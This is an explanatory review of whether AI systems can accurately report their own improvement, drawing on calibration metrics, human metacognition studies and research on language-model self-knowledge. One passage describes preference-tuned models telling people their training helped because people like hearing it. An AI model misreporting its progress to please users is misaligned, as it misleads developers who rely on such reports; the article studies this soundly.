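# Can AI systems accurately report whether their own performance is improving?

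## What does it mean for an AI system to know it is improving?

A self-report of improvement is a statement by an AI system that its own performance has gone up. A developer may ask a language model whether the latest round of training helped. A user may ask a chatbot whether its second draft is better than its first. A program that edits its own instructions must decide after each edit whether to keep it. Improvement here means a rise in performance on a stated task, measured the same way before and after, so anyone with those measurements can check whether a self-report is right.

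Judging whether one is improving is part of what psychologists call metacognition, the capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) divides this capacity into monitoring (forming a judgement about uncertainty, performance or progress) and control (acting on that judgement). A self-report puts monitoring into words, and it matters because the system may act on it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes loops in which a model gathers its own training data, updates itself and revises its outputs without continuous human supervision, while an automated evaluation steers the process. If the model is its own evaluator, a mistaken judgement that it has improved determines the next step.

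### How a model changes

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and can have a trillion or more of them. It works by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the parameters in several phases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes their usual order. Pretraining comes first and trains the model to predict tokens in an enormous body of text, which may take months for large commercial models. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller and narrower set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and typically takes minutes to hours. Developers then often add preference tuning, which pushes the model towards answers that people prefer, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Each phase after pretraining starts with the parameters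 from the previous one.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in this sequence. The Swiss project behind the Apertus models, for instance, published separate checkpoints from after pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). Checkpoints can also be much closer together, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about twenty per model from the first trillion tokens of pretraining. An experimenter can test every checkpoint in such a series on the same questions, ask each the same question about its progress, and compare the answers with the test results.

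Other changes don't alter the model's parameters. In self-refinement, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, often several times. The best-known version, Self-Refine, uses one model with three prompts, which van Duijn and colleagues describe as asking for an answer, then feedback on it, then a revision based on that feedback. In an agent loop, a model repeatedly uses a tool, for example to run a program or search the web, sees the result and decides what to do next. The software that keeps the loop running is called the harness. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that an agent can learn through further training of its model or through edits to its instructions, tools or long-term memory store. So "I have improved" may be a claim about the parameters, one piece of text, or the notes and code around a model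 whose parameters haven't changed.

A language model keeps no memory between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues treat it as a function from a prompt to an answer, and anything it should take into account from earlier has to be in the prompt, the text that makes up its context. A later checkpoint therefore has no memory of being an earlier one. In self-refinement, both drafts are usually in the context, so the model can compare them. An agent has access only to the parts of its past that the harness logged and passes back to it.

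### Measuring performance

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The most common score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. If one checkpoint answers 120 of 200 questions correctly and the next answers 140, accuracy has risen from 60% to 70%, though chance alone moves such scores a little. The comparison is valid only if both scores are measured the same way. For example, some benchmarks count a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so allowing five attempts instead of one raises the score of an unchanged model.

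Contamination can also make scores misleading. If test questions have leaked into the training data, a higher score may reflect memorized answers. Researchers therefore use a held-out test, whose questions are never used for training or for choosing between versions. If a developer tries ten versions and keeps the one with the best score on a test, that score is partly luck, and the developer needs new questions to measure how much.

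### Three ways to report a change

The simplest method is to ask a model to rate its ability at two times and subtract the first rating from the second. A model that rates itself 6 out of 10 at one checkpoint and 7 at a later one has implicitly reported a gain of one point. The second method is to ask the model directly, "Are you better at this than before?" The third is to ask the model, before each question on a test, how likely it is to answer correctly. These forecasts should rise as ability rises, and the change in their average is the reported change in ability.

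Medicine has long used the first two, because doctors need to know whether a treatment helped. Meyer, Richter and Raspe (2013), in *Agreement between pre-post measures of change and transition ratings*, call subtracting two ratings "indirect" measurement and asking the patient outright "direct" measurement. They add a hybrid, the then-test, in which the patient rates the present and, at the same sitting, rates the past again from memory. These methods can disagree, as an imagined consultation in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* shows. A patient rates his health 5 out of 10 and thinks it was a 9 six months ago, but the rating he gave at the time, which his doctor has on file, was a 3. Subtracting the recorded ratings gives an improvement of two points. The then-test gives a decline of four, and when asked directly, he says he is worse. He had forgotten how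 anxious he used to be, and his scale had also shifted, because six months ago he had not known how bad the symptoms could get.

Both problems have counterparts in AI systems. Subtracting an earlier self-rating from a later one works only if "7 out of 10" means the same thing both times, and fine-tuning may change how a model uses the scale. A direct comparison requires some access to the earlier state, and a checkpoint with no memory of its predecessor may have none.

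This is only partly a problem for forecasts, since each one refers to a particular question with a right or wrong outcome. Forecasts can also show whether a model recognizes where it has improved. Suppose training improves only a model's handling of fractions, raising its accuracy on a mixed arithmetic test by ten points. If its forecasts rise by ten points on every question, their average is the same as if they had risen only on the fraction questions, but they are much less informative.

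### Measures of confidence

Research on confidence has its own set of measures, nearly all of them built for judging a system at a single moment.

- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated system gives 70%, seven in ten are right.
- Overconfidence is average predicted success minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive. An average prediction of 80% with 60% of answers right makes 20 points.
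- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size. If half the answers carry 90% and 80% of them are right, and the other half carry 60% and 60% are right, the ECE is 5 points.
- The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better: 90% on a right answer costs 0.01, and 90% on a wrong one costs 0.81.
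- Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures, usually given as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly picked right answer carries more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counted as half. Take right answers at 90% and 60% and wrong ones at 70% and 50%: the right answer leads in three of the four pairings, so AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

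A system can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) describes a model that states 90% confidence on every question and is right on 90% of them. Its ECE is near zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the opposite case, a system that states 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. Its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but the system is extremely overconfident.

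Servajean and Servajean also identify a problem with comparisons over time. How well a system can tell its right answers from its wrong ones depends partly on its skill at the task, because that skill determines how much information is available for judging confidence. A rise in AUROC between two checkpoints may therefore be a by-product of greater skill. To address this, they use meta-d′, a measure from psychology. It builds on d′, which measures how well the system tells apart the two possible answers in a two-choice task. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ estimates how much of the available information the confidence ratings use, and a ratio of 1 is ordinarily optimal.

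### Judging a level and judging a change

None of these measures shows whether a system can tell that it has improved. Suppose training raises the true accuracy of two systems from 60% to 70%, and each system estimates its own accuracy before and after training.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| System A's estimate | 80% | 90% | +10 |
| System B's estimate | 65% | 65% | 0 |
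| System A's error | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| System B's error | +5 | −5 | −10 |

System A is badly overconfident both times and reports the change exactly. System B is never more than five points out about its level and misses the change completely. The arithmetic behind this is short. Write $a_1, a_2$ for the true accuracies, $r_1, r_2$ for the estimates, and $e = r - a$ for the error each time. The error in the reported change is

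$$(r_2 - r_1) - (a_2 - a_1) = e_2 - e_1.$$

A constant error cancels, however large it is. Small errors that point in opposite directions add up.

System B would have scored better than System A, or the same, on all the standard measures. If each system attaches its one estimate to every question, A has an ECE of 20 points at both checkpoints and B has an ECE of 5. A's Brier score goes from 0.28 to 0.25, and B's from about 0.24 to 0.21. AUROC is 0.5 for both throughout, since neither gives different estimates to different questions. B's Brier score improves although its estimate never changes, because the score depends partly on how often the system is right. A Brier score can therefore fall between checkpoints with no gain in self-knowledge.

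System A's error is also easier to fix. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that calibration can often be repaired afterward with a formula that maps stated confidence onto observed accuracy. Subtracting 20 points from each of System A's estimates corrects both the level and the change. No such formula helps with System B, because its two estimates are the same number.

Still, one exact answer does not show that System A can reliably track changes in its accuracy. It may add ten points after every round of training, regardless of the effect. In that case, if accuracy had dropped from 60% to 55%, it would still have reported 90%, and the reported gain would have been wrong by 15 points.

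### What a report could rest on

After a round of training that improved its performance, an AI system could say "yes, I am better" for several quite different reasons, and the sentence would be the same in each case.

The simplest basis for knowing is a record in the context. If the prompt contains test scores of 60% and 70%, or an agent's log of passed and failed attempts, the model can read them and answer correctly. This is enough for many purposes, but anyone else with the same record could do it. Privileged access is stronger, because it means knowledge of oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) makes it part of the definition of introspection, which must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with equal or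 less computation. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires only an accurate report and a causal link from the internal state to the report. Neither definition fits improvement well, because improvement is a fact about performance, not an internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the preferred terms for a model's knowledge of how it would behave include "self-modeling" and "self-knowledge", and knowledge of one's own improvement seems to belong in that category.

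Internal confidence is more likely to give the system information that an outsider lacks, but the term covers several things. Liu and colleagues list, among others, the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, the agreement among repeated samples, and the number it states when someone asks. Agreement among samples is output consistency, meaning how often a model gives the same answer to the same question, and a model can be perfectly consistent and wrong. Even a good confidence signal gives only the present level. To detect a change, the system also needs the earlier value, which a checkpoint on its own does not have. Without it, a report of improvement may be only a judgement of the present. Meyer and colleagues describe this in people as the present-state effect, in which a person who feels well infers that he must have got better without considering how he felt before.

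Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, which might leave traces that the model can report. Liu and colleagues use the term behavioural self-awareness for the capacity to describe learned behaviour without having seen a description of it. A model fine-tuned on chemistry might in this way describe itself as a chemistry specialist. To support a report of improvement, the trace would also have to contain information about success, since fine-tuning on wrong chemistry answers could leave much the same trace of the subject.

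A model can say that it is improving based only on general beliefs, without any self-knowledge. Text about software and AI often describes new versions that outperform old ones, and a model that has learned this pattern can apply it to itself as it would to any other product. Its answer will often be true, because developers mostly release models that did improve, but it would give the same answer after a round of training that made it worse.

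Finally, the model may be saying what people want to hear. Preference tuning rewards responses people like, so if people like to hear that their training run or feedback helped, the model learns to tell them so. Its report then depends on how the question is worded. The model will say yes when asked whether the new version is better, and may also say yes when asked in a worried tone whether something has gone wrong.

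## How accurately do people judge their own improvement?

Unlike model checkpoints, people can remember being less able. Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared people's judgements of their own learning with their test scores. Most of these studies examine how well people judge their current ability, and fewer examine how well they judge their improvement. People's accuracy in judging improvement varies a great deal with the information they have.

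*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) gave the distinction between monitoring and control its standard form. It describes an object level, which learns and remembers, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring passes information up to the meta level, and control passes instructions back down. Nelson and Narens treat introspection as an instrument whose distortions need measuring. In an earlier experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, college students studied each item until they were sure they would get everything right on the test, and then recalled 49%. They overestimated how well they knew the items, so they stopped studying too early.

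### Predicting the gain from more study

Kornell and Bjork (2009), in *A Stability Bias in Human Memory*, tested whether people expect to improve. Students learned 24 word pairs, such as "hill–valley" or "clemency–idiom", and later had to recall the second word when shown the first. In the basic version, each student completed one to four rounds of study and test and knew the number in advance. During the first round, students estimated their chance of recalling each pair on the last test. Students with four rounds should have given much higher numbers than students with one.

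They hardly did. The table gives the gain between one round and four, in percentage points, for six of the twelve experiments.

| Set-up | Actual gain | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of study and test, each student predicting for one test | 36 | 8 |
| Rounds of study only, then a single test | 24 | −7 |
| Each student predicting for all four tests, with different pairs for each | 53 | 3 |
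| The same, with the question about forgetting instead of remembering | 49 | 2 |
| The same as the third row, plus a warning that people underestimate their gains | 48 | 15 |
| Two predictions for every pair, one for the first test and one for the fourth | 51 | 20 |

None of the first four predicted changes differs reliably from zero. The students' predictions separated easy pairs from hard ones very well, so they were not answering carelessly. They also believed that studying works. In the last row, where the question practically forced them to compare one round with four, they predicted a gain, though less than half of the real one. Although they underestimated how much they would learn, most were overconfident about the first test.

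Experience helped somewhat. After their recall had risen by 53 points over four rounds, students predicted a gain of 20 points for a new list. Students who had studied repeatedly but taken only one test predicted 48% recall after one round and 49% after four, so people seem to need to see their scores rise before they expect another rise.

The usual explanation is that people cannot inspect the strength of a memory, so they infer it from cues such as fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind or can be taken in. Kornell, Rhodes and colleagues (2011) found in *The Ease of Processing Heuristic and the Stability Bias* that people expect to remember words better in larger type, although type size makes no difference to memory. Future study, by contrast, greatly improves memory but doesn't change how a word pair feels now. To take it into account, people have to apply a theory about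 how learning works. Kornell and Bjork think their students had the theory but mostly failed to use it.

By contrast, in an older experiment by Coyne (1985), participants' predictions rose with study time much as their scores did. They predicted their recall for six lists, with study times from 5 to 120 seconds, before seeing any of the words. Kornell and Bjork reply that study time was the only information participants had, so the set-up may have suggested the answer. That seems right, but Coyne's result also fits their own account, because without words to look at, participants had no sense of fluency to distract them from their belief that more study improves recall. Kornell and Bjork also accept that word pairs are unusually easy to learn by repetition, and that predictions might be more accurate for material such as a textbook chapter.

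### Confidence during practice

People who have already practised a task have more evidence to judge from, but they can still underestimate their performance. Koriat, Sheffer and Ma'ayan (2002), in *Comparing Objective and Subjective Learning Curves*, pooled 11 experimental conditions with 196 participants, who studied the same word pairs two to four times and forecast their recall of each pair every time. In the first round, the average forecast was 55.8% and actual recall was 52.6%. In later rounds, forecasts averaged 69.4% and recall averaged 81.0%. This shift from slight overconfidence to marked underconfidence is called the underconfidence-with-practice effect. It appeared regardless of whether participants learned which of their answers were right, who set the pace, or how many points they could earn.

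In one of the additional experiments, twenty students learned invented words by doing the actions the words stood for, such as touching an ear.

| Round | Forecast | Actual recall | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6% | 16.8% | +19.8 |
| 2 | 37.1% | 50.0% | −12.9 |
| 3 | 59.4% | 71.5% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 73.1% | 83.3% | −10.2 |

Between the first and second rounds, the students' recall rose by 33 points, but their forecasts rose by only half a point. Over the next two rounds, the forecasts rose almost exactly as much as recall did, though they stayed more than ten points too low. Measuring only calibration would therefore miss that the students judged their later improvement about right.

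This may make people seem better at judging their improvement than they are, though. Kornell and Bjork argue that people forecast roughly what they scored last time and leave out what they have learned since. The fourth forecast in the table, 73.1%, is close to the third score, 71.5%, as their explanation predicts. Forecasts made this way follow scores one test late, so they would keep rising for one test after learning had stopped.

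Koriat, Ma'ayan and colleagues (2006) explored a different explanation for the shift to underconfidence. People study both words of a pair together, which makes the answer look more obvious than it will when they see only the first word. Taking a test corrects this illusion. In their three experiments, the shift was largest for pairs that produce the illusion, and smaller when people made their forecasts after a delay and with only the first word in view. If this correction is part of the cause, subtracting one forecast from another will understate the gain of learners who discover that their first forecast was too high, because their monitoring has improved. It can't be the whole cause, since correcting an illusion would only bring forecasts down to actual performance, and these fell below it.

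With practice, people got better at telling which pairs they knew, though they underestimated how many they knew. Koriat and colleagues measured this discrimination with gamma, a correlation between forecast and outcome across items, which rose steadily from the first round to the fourth.

### Remembering an earlier self

Judging past performance is easier than predicting future performance, at least under good conditions. In another experiment, Kornell and Bjork took 26 students through four rounds, then asked half of them how many pairs they had got right on the first test and the other half how many they had got right on the fourth. Both groups gave estimates close to their actual scores. However, the conditions were very favourable, since the first test had taken place only minutes earlier and the students had received feedback on every answer. Each student also estimated only one score,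 so the experiment shows that people can recall a past level of performance, but it did not test whether they would have reported the difference correctly.

People judge their improvement less accurately when the skill is vaguer and the interval is longer. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, Conway and Ross (1984) studied students who had signed up for a study-skills course. All of them rated their own skills at the start, and then some took the course while others were put on a waiting list. Afterwards, Conway and Ross asked both groups to recall their original ratings. Students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they really had, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course did not improve grades, yet the students who took it expected better ones, and months later they remembered their grades as higher than they had been.

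Conway and Ross propose that people reconstruct the past from the present and a theory of what has changed since. A student who believes that study-skills courses work, and whose skills seem ordinary after taking one, can conclude that those skills must have been poor before. The student then sincerely reports an improvement that did not happen.

Sometimes, however, when people remember starting out worse than they first reported, the memory is more accurate than the report. In 1979 George Howard and colleagues evaluated a US Air Force workshop in communication skills that was meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves before and after, and by these ratings they had become more dogmatic. Interviews showed that the workshop had changed their idea of how dogmatic they had been to begin with. *Response-Shift Bias* (Howard, 1980) describes the general problem: training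 can change the standard by which people rate themselves. Even a randomized control group doesn't remove this bias, because the control group never acquires the new standard. Howard recommended a then-test, in which people rate their earlier selves after the training. In a college course where students' learning could be measured, ratings that used a then-test followed the real gains more closely than ordinary before-and-after ratings did.

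Response shift and the bias Conway and Ross found both lower people's view of their starting point, which enlarges the reported gain. Response shift corrects an earlier error, while the bias creates a new one. Conway and Ross could tell they had found a bias because they asked students to recall the number they had originally written down, which a new understanding of the scale doesn't change. A then-test asks for a fresh rating of the past, so you can't tell from the answer alone which process produced it.

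Later work has raised doubts about the then-test. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* examined how patients arrived at their answers. The method assumes that people who rate their past and present at one sitting apply the same standard to both, and that they remember their earlier state accurately. The patients' descriptions supported neither assumption. Their thinking generally differed more between the two ratings made together than between the two made at different times. *Back to the future* accepts that response shift is real but notes that it doesn't always occur. Both distortions can also be minor. In *Assessment of two different types of bias*, Schiekirka and Anders found signs of each among German medical students, but little effect on the estimated gain.

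### Effort, ease and speed

People can misjudge which of two lessons taught them more, because following a smooth explanation feels more like understanding than struggling with a problem does. *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning in Response to Being Actively Engaged in the Classroom* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. For one topic, half the students got a polished lecture while the other half worked through the same material in groups with an instructor's help. For the next topic they swapped. After each class the students took a test and rated how much they felt they had learned. They scored about half a standard deviation higher after the group work, but felt they had learned less from it by a similar margin.

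Experienced programmers made the same kind of error about their own speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation organization METR, recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer.

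The slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025. METR repeated the experiment with later tools and in February 2026 reported signs of a speed-up. Tasks with AI took about 18% less time among developers from the original trial and 4% less among new recruits, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where it would help most.

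The error in self-judgement does not depend on how good the tools are now. The participants were skilled and were judging work they had just done, yet they got the direction of the change wrong. They had not seen the same tasks done without AI, so they had to base the comparison on something else, perhaps how little effort the work took or a general belief that AI saves time. After finishing an average of about 15 tasks each, they gave an estimate that had hardly changed from their initial forecast.

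### When people do track their progress

People's choices about what to practise suggest that they can be sensitive to their own improvement. In *Humans Monitor Learning Progress in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), nearly 400 people played a guessing game about what cartoon monsters like to eat. Three of the four monster families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth followed none, so nobody could get better at it. Players got feedback on each guess and chose freely which family to practise next.

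The researchers then fitted mathematical models to these choices. Models that included recent learning progress, meaning the change in a player's success rate over the last several guesses, predicted the choices better than models with the success rate alone. This is evidence that players responded to change as well as level, since a player stuck at 60% and one climbing through 60% have the same success rate. But nobody had to say how much they had improved, and a person might act on their progress without being able to put a number on it. Still, the result counts against any general claim that people cannot detect their own improvement, because players detected some of the trend over a short period with frequent feedback.

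### What could carry over to a language model

Any system, human or not, that cannot measure its own skill directly has to infer it from cues. For an AI model, one possible cue is how consistent its outputs are. The word-pair experiments suggest that such a cue may indicate current skill but not whether that skill has changed.

Response shift could also affect AI systems. Fine-tuning a model on expert work could plausibly raise the standard it judges itself by, so that it rates itself lower even though it has improved. A then-test would help little, because a checkpoint has no memory of its predecessor to re-rate. Unlike the study-skills students, whose theory distorted a real memory, the checkpoint would have only a theory about what training does.

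The underconfidence-with-practice effect is less likely to transfer, at least between checkpoints. If forecasts follow the last test score, the effect depends on remembering that score. On the rival account, it depends on having taken the test. An agent whose log contains its earlier results is closer to the human case. It could repeat the last score as its forecast, as people seem to, or compute the trend from the log, as the monster game suggests people roughly do when feedback is frequent. The developers' mistake would be harder for the agent to avoid, because when it changes its instructions and then completes a task, it has no record of how that task would have gone with the old instructions.

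## How well can a model judge its ability at a single moment?

Subtracting an earlier self-rating from a later one measures change only if both ratings contain information about the model. So it matters how closely a model's estimates track its ability at a single moment, and what those estimates are based on.

### Predicting which questions it can answer

Much of the current research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic that obtained two kinds of estimate from language models with up to 52 billion parameters. For P(True), a model wrote an answer and then gave the probability that it was correct. For P(IK), short for "I know", the researchers trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, how often the model's answers would be right. If 12 of 20 sampled answers to a question are right, the ideal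 P(IK) is 0.6.

The P(True) estimates were well calibrated once the prompt contained some examples, and they improved with model size. They also improved when a model was shown several of its own answers before judging one of them. P(IK) worked well on the kind of question it was trained on. When trained only on trivia, it still separated the arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions a model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities for those questions were poorly calibrated.

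P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question, or a useful hint for a maths problem. This is a small case of tracking a change in ability, because the document makes a right answer more likely. But the model could read the cause of this change in the prompt, whereas nothing in the prompt shows that training has changed a model's parameters.

Kadavath and colleagues noticed that a model predicting its own successes may have learned only which questions are hard for everyone, a problem later researchers have kept running into. To check for this, Kadavath's team compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different data. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's.

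### What a model learns when it learns to forecast

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what such a forecast is based on. They gave ten small open models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. They measured accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the correct option. The test questions covered different topics from the training questions, so a model that had learned to forecast its accuracy on surgery and pharmacology, for example, then had to forecast it on ophthalmology.

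Before training, the researchers asked each model for its percentage chance of being right. The answers were almost unrelated to the model's accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect linear one. After training, the average correlation was 0.73, but the method of getting the estimate had changed too. The first figure is for percentages that the models wrote, while the second is for estimates from a probe, a simple formula that turns the network's internal activity into a number. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce an informative estimate, but not that the model could put it into words.

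The trained forecasts turned out to follow two different things. One was accuracy. The other was output consistency, which Yax and colleagues calculate from the model's answer probabilities as

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks at random. Three invented questions with four options each show how it can come apart from accuracy.

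| | Right option | Three wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| The model has no idea | 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| The model firmly believes something false | 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A forecast based on consistency is high whether a model keeps choosing the right answer or the same wrong one, and the trained models had much the same problem on unfamiliar topics. On the new medical topics, for example, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts had a correlation of 0.81 with its accuracy but 0.94 with its consistency. The forecasts were high for questions it nearly always got right, lower for questions it sometimes got right, and high again for many questions it nearly always got wrong, because it kept choosing the same wrong option. Its accuracy on many questions was below 25%, the level of chance, but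 none of its forecasts were.

On arithmetic, the same model's forecasts instead followed accuracy (a correlation of 0.99) more closely than consistency (0.84). The new topic here was multiplication by a single digit, which closely resembles the sums and harder multiplications the model had trained on. When models trained on arithmetic forecast their accuracy in science or medicine, their forecasts followed consistency again. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more the forecast followed consistency instead of accuracy.

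Yax and colleagues compare a model's knowledge of its consistency to first-person knowledge, and its knowledge of its accuracy on familiar topics to third-person knowledge. A model can read its consistency from its own state for any question. Its knowledge of its accuracy is more like a track record, which an outsider could learn from the same examples. The models learned to use consistency early in training and the track record later.

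Consistency and a track record are both weak evidence of improvement. If further training makes a model give the same answers more consistently, a forecast based on consistency will rise even if the answers are wrong. A track record can go out of date whenever the model changes. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might rely on something better, but this experiment didn't include them.

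### Choosing which problems to attempt

After the training in that experiment, each network could forecast the original model's accuracy but could no longer answer questions itself. A practical system has to answer questions and forecast its own accuracy with the same parameters, and learning to forecast may change how well it answers.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six open models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. To find the right decision for a model, they had it try each question five times. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded. A multiple-choice science question needed three successes because it is easier to guess correctly.

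They scored the decisions by macro F1, which weights both choices equally and penalizes a model for making a choice wrongly and for failing to make it when it should. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always makes the same choice gets at most 0.5. On maths, the four untrained Qwen models scored between 0.49 and 0.53, largely because they tried to solve nearly every problem.

The most direct remedy, fine-tuning a model to output the correct decision, often severely damaged its ability to solve problems. On average, the models kept only 34% of their problem-solving performance in maths and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning worked much better. The model wrote out some reasoning and a decision, and got a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. Scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.89 in maths and between 0.57 and 0.69 in science, and on average the models kept all of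 their problem-solving performance.

The researchers could see the damage because they measured every model's ability again after training and graded its decisions against the new results. As fine-tuning went on, one model's decisions in science fitted its original abilities better and better while its actual ability fell. If the researchers had graded those decisions against the original results, they would have wrongly concluded that the model's self-knowledge was improving.

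A model's average score could also stay the same while the model starts solving some problems and stops solving as many others. Yang and colleagues checked for this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning, question by question, in eight maths and coding set-ups. On average, 4.5% of questions switched between solvable and unsolvable. If an unchanged model were measured twice, 5.4% would be expected to switch, because five attempts at a borderline problem can give different results each time. Within the precision of the test, the training had left the models' ability unchanged.

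It is less clear how much of this success came from knowledge of the particular model. When the researchers shuffled each model's maths decisions among the questions of the same benchmark, scores fell by only 3 to 10 points, so much of the success came from distinguishing hard benchmarks from easy ones, and a smaller part from judging individual questions.

In another test, models trained on maths or science made decisions on 722 coding problems, which were compared with the results of an unrelated model, OLMoE. After controlling for OLMoE's success rate, the decisions still correlated at 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success rate. After controlling for the model's own success rate, they correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's. So the decisions reflected something more specific than general difficulty, though a comparison model from the same family might have explained more of the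 correlation.

Another test comes close to comparing two checkpoints. The small Qwen3-1.7B attempted almost exactly the share of problems it could solve when it used its own learned decisions about which to attempt. When it used the decisions learned by the stronger Qwen3-8B, the share it attempted was 11 percentage points too high. The stronger model's self-assessment was therefore higher, as it must be if subtracting one from the other is to show improvement. But the researchers had trained each model on its own measured results, so the difference came from those measurements.

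### Does a model know itself better than another model could?

If a model estimates its ability only from how hard tasks generally are and from its past results, an outside observer with the same information could estimate it just as well. Researchers disagree about whether models also have access to information about themselves that an observer lacks.

The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as the second character of their reply to a prompt, or whether they would choose the wealth-seeking option in a business decision. The models did badly at first. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If only the examples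 mattered, both should have predicted the first model equally well.

In tests by Binder and colleagues, models predicted their own behaviour better than another model did. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, as its accuracy levelled off at about 35%. The researchers suggest that a model simulates its reply internally and then reads off the property in question. That would explain why the models failed when the reply was long, for example when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would be swayed by hints or by a user's doubts, which is more useful to know. It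 predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that any model resembles itself more than another model. If Llama's guesses about "what a model would say" reflect its own habits, they will fit Llama best even if Llama doesn't introspect, and they would fit a near-copy of Llama almost as well. A fair test therefore has to account for how similar the models are.

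For their own test, the researchers used 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English, or which of two words better continued a text. They then compared its answers with the probabilities that it and every other model assigned to those sentences or words. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict. On the grammar questions, that match was weak, with correlations no higher than 0.25.

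The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Song and colleagues didn't fine-tune their models to predict themselves, and the models in *Looking Inward* were also poor at this before fine-tuning. Song and colleagues also accept that larger, closed models might do better. But their objection still applies to the positive result in *Looking Inward*. Llama and GPT-4o are very different models, and a near-copy of Llama might have predicted Llama's behavior much better than GPT-4o did.

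For reports of improvement, the most relevant question is whether a model has special knowledge of when it is right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested this by having five models predict whether five models' answers were correct, and found no consistent advantage for a model judging itself. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues think that such tests can miss a real advantage. Models tend to succeed or fail together, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a model that knows only whether it would itself succeed can predict another model's success quite well.

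To get around this, they looked at questions that one model answered correctly and another didn't. They trained probes to predict a model's success from its own internal activity or from another model's. Across all questions, the two sources usually predicted success about equally well. On the questions where only one model was right, using the model's own activity was about 5% better for factual questions and no better for maths. This comparison puts the probe that uses the other model's activity at a disadvantage, because anything it picks up about that model's success leads to the wrong prediction on these questions. But that disadvantage could only arise if the internal activity contains something specific to each model, so the result still supports a small amount of private information about factual memory. It doesn't show that a model can report that information when asked.

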